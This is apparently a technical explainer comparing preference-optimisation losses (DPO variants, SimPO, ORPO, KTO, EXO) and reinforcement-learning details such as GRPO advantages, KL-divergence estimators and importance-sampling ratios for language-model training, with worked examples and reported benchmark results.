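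They attribute displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward. A softmax policy is always normalised, though, so the gap is really in the data, which contain nothing about other responses. For long texts they replace each probability by its geometric mean per token. This makes the penalty more stable, but it no longer preserves the pair's actual total probability. The resulting method, N-DPO, did better than the supervised terms on AlpacaEval 2 (win rates adjusted for length):

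| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

For Llama, average scores on seven knowledge and reasoning tests rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 with DPO. The supervised term did help Mistral, giving it the largest gain on those tests, 3.9 points. With SimPO, which uses no reference model, the same penalty had mixed results.

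### Changing the divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty from which DPO is derived. If t = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), an f-divergence is the average of f(t) under the reference model, and the KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. With a general f-divergence as the penalty, the derivative f′(t) replaces log t in the DPO loss.

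The resulting loss is provably the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, a policy can move probability to other responses without being penalized for it. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every response in the data ends up with t no higher than the value that minimizes f. For KL that value is 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the preferred response loses at least 63% of its probability. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, it is 0.57. Avoiding this forced loss requires an f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above.

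SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, where t is the response's probability divided by its reference value. This function has its minimum at 1 and is not convex. The implicit reward becomes β (log t)/t. With β = 0.01, a rejected response reaches an implicit reward of −4.6 when its probability falls to a hundredth of the reference value. Under DPO, its log probability would have to fall by 460 nats. SquaredPO can therefore reach a low loss with much smaller changes in probability.

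They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates against the starting model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model, so part of its stability may come from changing the model little. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost some probability on average under SquaredPO. This is consistent with the theory, because the condition on f is necessary but may not be sufficient.

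### When displacement is harmless

Some loss of probability is to be expected even from perfect training. For responses drawn from the reference model,

E_{y∼π_ref}[log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref‖π_θ),

which is negative as soon as the policy changes. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues concluded from this that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. That goes too far, because preferred responses are the winners of comparisons and not ordinary draws. But the effect can outweigh the advantage of winning. In the four-response example, let judges compare pairs of independent draws from the reference. Since "indeed" is uncommon and the judges are inconsistent, 54% of the winners lack it. Moving from the reference to the exact optimum at β = 1 changes the winners' average log-probability by

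0.459 × 0.371 − 0.541 × 0.322 = −0.004.

By Razin and colleagues' definition this is likelihood displacement, although the policy is the best possible one.

In long responses, a few tokens can account for much of the fall. Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats under DPO in Llama 3.1 8B, while the token that fell most in each response typically lost about 10 nats. A 10-nat drop in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. If a different word is now more likely at that point, the model's answers may be just as good or better. This helps explain how DPO can improve chat quality while preferred responses lose probability.

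Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where a request has many good answers. Refusal training is riskier because the probability lost by one refusal can go to a harmful answer. The log-probabilities of the training pairs look much the same whether displacement is benign or harmful, so a developer has to sample responses to find out which it is.

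## Length, reference model and other choices in scoring a response

A preference loss scores each response and then compares the scores. DPO's score is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, summed over the tokens. Other losses take the mean instead of the sum, drop the reference model, or score each response without pairing it with another.

### Sum and mean

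Suppose a 20-token response has a log-probability of −20 nats and a 100-token response has −60. Summing the token log-probabilities ranks the short response higher, since it is e⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable, but averaging them ranks the long response higher, at −0.6 nats per token against −1.0.

The sum is the log-probability that sampling returns exactly that response. The mean measures how predictable its tokens are on average. The exponential of the mean is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.37 and 0.55. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the geometric mean is not a true probability. In the four-response example the geometric means are 0.65, 0.56, 0.45 and 0.58, which add up to 2.24.

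Padding can also raise a response's mean. Adding 20 tokens of probability 0.99 to the short response raises its mean from −1.0 to −0.505, which is higher than the long response's mean.

### Why summed log-ratios can favour longer responses

Suppose a model ends its response with probability 0.02 at every position, so that the average length is 50 tokens. If training halves this probability to 0.01, the average length doubles, and the log-probability of every token other than the end token rises by log(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102 nats. When the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the difference between their summed log-ratios rises by about 1.02. This lowers the DPO loss, although the model has only learned to write longer responses.

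If the rejected response is the longer one, the same change increases the loss. The bias therefore depends on the data, and judges often prefer longer answers. Lambert notes that GPT-4, which labels many preference datasets, has a known length bias. Dividing each log-ratio by its response's length weakens the effect. For responses of 200 and 100 tokens, the change in the end token raises the DPO margin by 0.10 at β = 0.1, but the length-normalised margin by only 0.018 at OLMo 3's β of 5.

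*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports the rank correlation between a response's length and its mean log-probability on held-out text. It was 0.59 after DPO, 0.34 after the paper's own method, SimPO, and 0.82 after a version of SimPO that summed log-probabilities instead of averaging them. But a high correlation does not imply long outputs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers became 3% shorter with DPO and 4% shorter with SimPO, while SimPO made Gemma 2 9B's answers 17% longer. CPO, which sums log-probabilities without a reference model, increased length most clearly, with responses about 50% longer than SimPO's.

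The reference model cancels the initial effect of length, because every log-ratio is zero at the start of DPO training. Without a reference, a longer preferred response with log-probability −60 starts 40 nats behind a rejected one with −20, and the pair counts as badly misranked under the loss.

R-DPO keeps the reference model and adds α times the length to the score. Length then accounts for part of each preference, so the policy only has to account for the rest. The policy's target is the tilted distribution for the reward r − α × length. In Meng and colleagues' tests, adding the length term changed DPO's win rate by −0.6 to +2.3 points.

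### The main losses

In the table, L is the log-probability of a response under the policy, ρ is its log-ratio to the reference, T is its number of tokens, and p̄ = exp(L/T). The scores of the preferred and rejected responses are s_w and s_l. The link function turns the scores into a loss.

| Method | Score s | Link function | Added term | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βρ | −log σ(s_w − s_l) | – | yes |
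| IPO | ρ | (s_w − s_l − 1/(2β))² | – | yes |
| R-DPO | βρ + αT | −log σ(s_w − s_l) | – | yes |
| CPO | βL | −log σ(s_w − s_l) | −λL_w | no |
| SimPO | βL/T | −log σ(s_w − s_l − γ) | – | no |
| ORPO | log[p̄/(1 − p̄)] | −λ log σ(s_w − s_l) | −log p̄_w | no |
| KTO | βρ | λ_D[1 − σ(s − z)] if good, λ_U σ(s − z) if bad | – | yes |
| Token-level DPO | βρ + βK | −log σ(s_w − s_l) | – | yes |
| EXO | βρ | KL from the model's verdict to a smoothed label | – | yes |

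### SimPO

SimPO changes DPO by replacing the sum of token log-probabilities with their mean, removing the reference model, and requiring the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a margin γ. Meng and colleagues argue that the training score should match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the mean log-probability. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher mean in only about half of the training pairs. The argument fits beam search, which often ranks candidates by their mean, but ordinary sampling draws each response with a probability determined by the sum.

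To find the policy that SimPO aims for, suppose that the comparisons cover every pair and follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, and set γ = 0. At the exact minimum, the score equals the reward up to a constant c(x) for each prompt, so

(β/T) log π(y|x) = r(x, y) + c(x),

π(y|x) = exp(T [r(x, y) + c(x)]/β),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model does not appear, and the reward now counts in proportion to length. In the four-response example at β = 1:

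| Response | Reference | Tilted distribution π* | SimPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.420 | 0.304 | 0.129 |
| Yes indeed | 0.180 | 0.261 | 0.371 |
| No | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.129 |
| No indeed | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.371 |

"Yes" and "No" have equal rewards, so π* keeps "Yes" 2.1 times as probable as "No", as in the reference model. SimPO makes them equally probable, so its optimum does not solve the KL-regularised problem for this reward and reference model.

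Dividing by length breaks the derivation. Removing the reference alone would not, because a loss with summed log-probabilities and no reference is the same as DPO with a reference that makes all responses equally likely. The KL penalty then becomes an entropy bonus.

The margin also changes the best-fitting score difference. If judges prefer one response by 2 to 1, that difference is 0.693 without a margin and 1.20 with γ = 1. The margin pushes the scores further apart and does nothing to keep the policy near its starting point, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists it as SimPO's regulariser.

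In SimPO, only the learning rate, the data and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. DPO has a similar weakness when preferences are unanimous, so the two methods may differ less in practice than in their formulas.

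In their experiments, SimPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
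| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Length normalisation mattered most to SimPO's performance. Without it, SimPO's win rates on the two Mistral models fell to 11.9% and 19.1%, below DPO's, and the outputs became long and repetitive. Without the margin, the win rates fell to 16.8% and 30.9%. SimPO also used about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a simple DPO program, though computing DPO's reference log-probabilities in advance would remove the memory advantage.

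### ORPO

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They had noticed that fine-tuning a small model on preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more probable. Their loss adds a penalty based on the odds p̄/(1 − p̄) to the usual supervised loss.

The odds are 0.58 for the 20-token response and 1.22 for the 100-token response. The longer response's odds are 2.1 times as high as the shorter one's, while its geometric mean is 1.5 times as high. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. That would be correct if the odds were computed from the response's actual probability, but they are computed from the geometric mean. The 100-token response has odds of 1.22 and an actual probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

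ORPO has no reference model either, so its optimum is not π*. The supervised term pulls the policy towards the distribution of preferred responses in the data, and the odds term pushes it away from rejected responses. The data therefore constrain the policy, as the reference model does in DPO.

Hong and colleagues report a 12.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B trained with ORPO, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr β, a DPO model built on the same base. Their own DPO baseline was weak, and with Llama 2 7B it produced outputs they could not evaluate. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that two stages worked better than one for Llama 3.1 8B. One-stage ORPO reached 14.8%, while supervised fine-tuning followed by the odds term alone reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

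### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only responses labeled good or bad, not pairs. The name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, this point is z, β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. *SLIME* (2026) writes out the loss, which pushes good responses above z and bad ones below it. Meng and colleagues' version of the loss has the wrong sign for bad responses. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for a shortage of either label.

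In a pair, the term β log Z(x) cancels, but a single response has no partner to cancel it. KTO uses z as a common baseline instead, and this changes the optimum. Suppose people label the same response good a fraction a of the time. With equal weights of 1 and z held fixed, the average loss is

a[1 − σ(s − z)] + (1 − a) σ(s − z) = a + (1 − 2a) σ(s − z).

If a, the fraction of people who approve, is above one half, the KTO loss keeps falling as s rises, whether a is 51% or 99%. If a is below one half, the loss keeps falling as s drops. KTO therefore pushes s in the direction the majority favors, whereas DPO fits the log-odds of a preference.

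A response's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(s − z)[1 − σ(s − z)], which is 0.25 at s = z and only 0.007 when s is 5 above or below z. A good response with a very low score therefore gets almost no weight, while DPO gives the most weight to the pairs it misranks most badly. Giving such examples little weight helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if they are merely difficult.

KTO's practical advantage is that it can use data DPO cannot. *KTO* (2024) reports that a Llama 7B model trained with KTO matched or exceeded one trained with DPO, even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses. This advantage disappears when full pairs are available, and KTO scored below DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings.

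### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reference model but control divergence from it differently. They found that during DPO training on film reviews, the policy's next-token distributions moved away from the reference model's faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones.

Their objective scores each token by its advantage, on the assumption that the reference model will write the rest of the response. It then subtracts a KL penalty at that token. For the optimal policy,

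advantage = β log(π_θ/π_ref) + β KL(π_ref‖π_θ),

where the KL compares the two next-token distributions in that context. Adding this up over the response gives the score βρ + βK, with K the sum of the KL terms. A large K on the rejected response raises its score and hence the loss, so training holds it down.

However, a large K on the preferred response lowers the loss. A second version of the method, TDPO₂, therefore blocks the gradient through that term and multiplies the whole correction by a weight α. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO scored 59.4% on the researchers' measure of alignment, the first version, which follows directly from the derivation, scored 60.1%, and TDPO₂ scored 67.3%. TDPO₂'s responses were also more diverse than DPO's.

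The token-level target also differs from π*. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, π* opens with "Yes" 47% of the time and the token-level target only 27%. "No" looks like the better opening because the reference model adds "indeed" more often after it, but the trained policy adds "indeed" almost every time after either word.

### Exact optimisation (EXO)

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, change the direction of the divergence used to fit the policy. Reward maximisation minimises the reverse KL to π*. They prove that a generalised DPO, which compares many responses using soft labels from a reward model, instead minimises the forward KL as the number of responses grows. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals π*, so the direction matters only if the policy cannot represent π*.

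In the earlier example of a target split between "Yes" and "No indeed", the forward KL made a limited policy spread its probability over all four responses. The reverse KL would make the policy concentrate its probability on one of the two good responses. Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse KL because the policy then produces fewer bad responses, though it also loses one of the good ones.

For a single pair, EXO compares the model's verdict (σ(u), σ(−u)), where u = s_w − s_l, with a smoothed label (1 − ε, ε). It minimises the KL from the verdict to the label, while DPO with smoothed labels minimises the KL from the label to the verdict. The two agree when every judge gives the same verdict. If a fraction a of judges prefer the first response, EXO's minimum is at

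u = (2a − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε).

With a = 2/3 and ε = 0.01, this gives a preference probability of 0.82 instead of 0.67. The pairwise version therefore does not generally recover Bradley-Terry preferences. The proof that EXO follows the reward-maximising gradient covers only the version with a reward model and many responses.

In the summarisation experiment with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 rated pairwise EXO's summaries above the dataset's preferred ones 55.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for DPO. With a reward model, EXO reached 64.0% and PPO 52.0%. The main comparison used the same hyperparameters for EXO and DPO, which may not suit both methods.

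### Comparisons under equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the loss matters. They gave eight losses the same supervised starting model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They also gave ORPO a separate supervised stage and a β of its own. The best results were:

| Loss | Compares | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
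|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairs | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairs | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairs | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | single responses | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | single responses | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| NCA | single responses | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| ASFT | single responses | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, nearly all the losses did equally well. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of chat ability, the four pairwise losses were within 2.5 points of each other, with overlapping error margins, and all beat the four that score responses separately. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. Using a reference model in the score made no consistent difference, though DPO and IPO did better when the starting model had been trained on only 1–5% of the supervised data.

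Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses on single responses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't affect a pairwise loss. They did not test KTO, so its place in this ranking is uncertain.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. None significantly beat DPO's 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. These results are only limited evidence that the losses are equivalent, because ORPO was 4.1 points ahead of DPO and still missed the strict threshold for significance. Li also ran SimPO with β = 0.1 instead of the recommended 2.0 to 2.5. At that setting, the average log-probability of a preferred response would have to exceed that of the rejected one by 5 nats per token to reach the margin of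 0.5. Li describes EXO as an exponentiated gradient method, so those runs may not test Ji and colleagues' loss.

At 7 billion parameters, the ranking reversed. SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Much of the gap between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning came from differences in formatting. When the marking program accepted answers in any format, SimPO scored about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning about 80.3%.

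Other choices can matter more than the loss. Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the algorithm. DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. So when a new loss beats an untuned DPO baseline by a few points, the difference may come from the settings rather than the loss.

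## Optimising with sampled responses: policy gradients and KL estimates

DPO and its variants need only the log-probabilities of responses in a dataset. To directly maximise the KL-penalised reward, we need the policy's expected reward and its KL divergence from the reference, which are both sums over every possible response. These sums have too many terms to compute for a real model, so reinforcement learning estimates them from responses sampled from the policy.

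### The policy gradient

In the expected reward Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y), only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, we have ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling a few of them gives an estimate of it. This method, called REINFORCE, never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a program that runs tests on code.

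If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, failing responses add nothing to the average. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that each update is then a maximum likelihood step on the model's own passing responses. The difference from supervised fine-tuning is that the policy keeps generating new training data as it changes.

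In the four-response example, the derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to the logit of "indeed" after "Yes" is 0.7 for "Yes indeed", −0.3 for "Yes" and 0 for the other two responses. With a reward of 0.693 for "indeed", the gradient at the reference is 0.18 × 0.693 × 0.7 = 0.087.

### Baselines and group averages

We can subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

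E_{y∼π_θ}[b ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. If b is the average reward, 0.263, the expected value in the example is still 0.18 × 0.430 × 0.7 + 0.42 × (−0.263) × (−0.3) = 0.087. But the variance of a single sample's contribution falls from 0.035 to 0.011, so about a third as many samples give the same precision.

The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response whose reward it adjusts. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, averages over the whole group of G responses, including the response itself. Including it multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G but leaves its direction unchanged.

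GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four passes, its adjusted reward, called the advantage, is 1.73, and the other three get −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

This division changes the objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate for the prompt. The derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. GRPO therefore puts more weight on very hard and very easy prompts than maximising the pass rate would. Small groups limit this effect because a group with equal rewards gives no gradient. At a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no pass.

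### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The penalty needs an estimate too. Let c = π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) for a response sampled from the policy. Three common estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

K1 = −log c,

K2 = (log c)²/2,

K3 = c − 1 − log c.

With the tilted distribution π* at β = 1 as the policy, the four-response example gives:

| Responses | Probability under π* | c | K1 | K2 | K3 |
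|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "indeed" | 0.449 | 1.38 | −0.322 | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| With "indeed" | 0.551 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.060 |

K1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages, so it is unbiased. K3 adds c − 1 to K1. The average of c − 1 under the policy is Σ_y π_ref(y|x) − 1 = 0, so K3 is also unbiased. K3 is never negative, because log c ≤ c − 1. K2 is slightly biased, with an average of 0.0612 here when the KL divergence is 0.0597.

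In this example, K1 has a standard deviation of 0.345, nearly six times the KL it estimates, so we would need about 3,300 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the KL. K3 has a standard deviation of 0.0016, so one sample is enough.

K3 loses this advantage when the policy has moved far from the reference. Suppose a response has probability 10⁻² under the reference and 10⁻⁶ under the policy. K1 for this response is −9.2, but K3 is about 9,990. The policy produces the response on average once in a million draws, so most samples don't include it, and the K3 estimate from a sample that does is far too high.

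Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared K1 and K3 using GPT-2 before and after DPO training to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. K1 gave an average KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute K3's low average to numerical instability. The samples may also have missed rare responses with large c, since the difference between the two averages is the sampled average of c − 1, which was −0.48 but should be zero. These figures use the ratio for the whole response. Training programs usually compute K3 for each token and add up the results, which keeps the ratios smaller.

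Amini and colleagues propose a better estimate, called Rao-Blackwellisation, based on the chain rule for KL divergence. At each position of a sampled response, it replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. In the four-response example, the estimate is 0.0600 for a response that opens with "Yes" and 0.0591 for one that opens with "No". They prove that the method is unbiased and never has a higher variance than K1. It needs no extra run of the network, because the network has already computed every token's probability at each position. In their experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

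They also derived a gradient estimate of this kind and trained 18 models with it and 18 with K1, at various values of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimate.

### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

A training program needs the gradient of the KL divergence rather than its value. When θ changes, both the estimate K and the probability of sampling each response change, so the gradient has two parts:

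∇E_{y∼π_θ}[K] = E_{y∼π_θ}[∇K] + E_{y∼π_θ}[K ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

If a developer adds βK to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed data and computes only the first part. If the developer subtracts βK from the reward, the policy gradient supplies only the second. Treating the whole response as a single choice, the expected gradients are:

| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
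|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) |
| K2 | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | – |
| K3 | ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |

The gradient of K1 is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero by the same argument as for baselines. Adding K1 to the loss therefore contributes noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. K1 gives exactly the right gradient when it is included in the reward instead. K2 gives the right gradient in the loss, although its value is a biased estimate of the KL.

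When K3 is used in the loss, its gradient is (1 − c) ∇log π_θ. The first term averages to zero under the policy. Multiplying by c turns an average under the policy into one under the reference, so the second term becomes −E_{y∼π_ref}[∇log π_θ], the gradient of the forward KL. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) call this penalty incidental because it comes entirely from the term c − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but scales the penalty by λ.

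Using K3 in the loss therefore leads to the target for a forward KL penalty instead of π*. The two targets are nearly the same in the four-response example at β = 1, but at β = 0.1, "indeed" has probability 0.998 under π* and only 0.916 under the forward KL target.

K3 in the reward is worse, because it subtracts the forward KL, which the developer wanted to keep small, from the reverse KL. Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5 under the reference. A policy that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a reverse KL of 0.64 and a forward KL of 1.61, so the penalty is −0.98 and the policy is rewarded for moving away from the reference. This reward has no upper limit, since the forward KL grows without bound as one probability approaches zero, while the reverse KL stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

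A penalty added to the loss token by token omits each token's effect on the KL at later positions. With K3, the penalty pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference in the contexts the policy has reached, and Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. To get the gradient of the KL between whole responses, we multiply each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. We can leave out earlier log-ratios because, like a baseline, they don't change the expected gradient.

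### Where to put the penalty in practice

Many programs put K3 in the loss, following GRPO. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both on 7,500 competition mathematics problems using RLOO, with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1. In a second set of experiments, the responses came from policies that were several updates old, as happens when sampling and training run in parallel:

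| Placement | Fresh samples | Older samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | stable, best scores | stable |
| K3 in the loss | stable, lower scores | stable |
| K1 in the loss | unstable in some runs | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | unstable |

The two failures fit the theory. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also outperformed K3 in the loss. With older samples, training was unstable without a penalty, and the two stable placements prevented this instability.

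Gradient bias may not explain the whole difference in scores. Shah and colleagues compared the methods at the same β, but the same β can restrain the policy more in one placement than in the other, and scores fell as β rose. Tang and Munos instead compared rewards at the same KL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and K3 in the loss did about as well as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal.

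The bias mattered more when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one whose distribution was initially far from its own. Using K3 in the loss did little to reduce KL(π_θ‖π_ref), while the correct token-by-token gradient reduced it steadily. Including the effect on later tokens in the gradient reduced it faster still, especially with less noisy versions of the estimate.

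Putting K1 in the reward also causes trouble when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose both responses in a group of two pass, with K1 values of 5 and 7 nats. At β = 0.001 their penalised rewards are 0.995 and 0.993, but after normalisation their advantages are +1 and −1. Any other positive β would give the same result, so β no longer controls the penalty in such a group. Yao, Wang and colleagues report that training collapsed in their experiments with K1 in the reward. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why Shah and colleagues did not have this problem.

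As a remedy, Yao, Wang and colleagues compute the GRPO advantage from the original rewards, then subtract at each token β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. Compared with putting K3 in the loss, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct in their main experiment with a large model.

### Samples from an older policy

Generating responses takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers often sample a large batch and use it for several updates. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response:

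E_{y∼π_θ}[f(y)] = E_{y∼π_old}[(π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) f(y)].

The ratio is a product with one factor per token, so it can become extreme. As in the χPO example, a 1% rise in the probability of every token gives a 1,000-token response a ratio of about 21,000, and a 1% fall gives 0.00004. In practice, increases and decreases partly cancel. But if the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the whole ratio still has a standard deviation of about 3.3. If the standard deviation per token is 0.1, that of the whole ratio is about 150, and a few responses dominate the average.

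PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, w_t. They also limit how far one batch can push the policy by maximising

min(w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps w_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%, but if its probability has risen, its weight has no upper limit.

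Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s = (π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/T),

and clips whole responses. In the example with 1,000 tokens, s is 1.01 instead of 21,000.

To compare the three kinds of ratio, suppose an update raises the toy model's probability of opening with "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.9 and changes nothing else:

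| Response | Old | New | Whole ratio | Token ratios | GSPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | 1.22 |
| Yes indeed | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1, 1 | 1.14 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25, 1 | 0.50 |
| No indeed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.63 |

Only the ratio for the whole response gives the correct new probability of "indeed", which is 0.18 × 1.5 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.32. The token ratio for "indeed" is 1 in both rows, although the policy now reaches the context "Yes" more often and "No" less often. GSPO's ratios give 0.332, and they differ between "Yes" and "Yes indeed" only because one is longer. GSPO is therefore not exact importance sampling either, and it introduces some bias to greatly reduce noise.

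Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of parameters ("experts") for each token. GSPO trained more efficiently than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Its clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 allow the ratio for a whole 1,000-token response to range from 0.74 to 1.49. One update changed about 10% of the experts that the model chose for the same response. GRPO needed Routing Replay, which reuses the old choice of experts, to train properly, but GSPO did not.

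There is weaker evidence that GSPO's ratio itself is responsible. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same model with GSPO's clipping but without its ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those from training with the weight, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of the effect.

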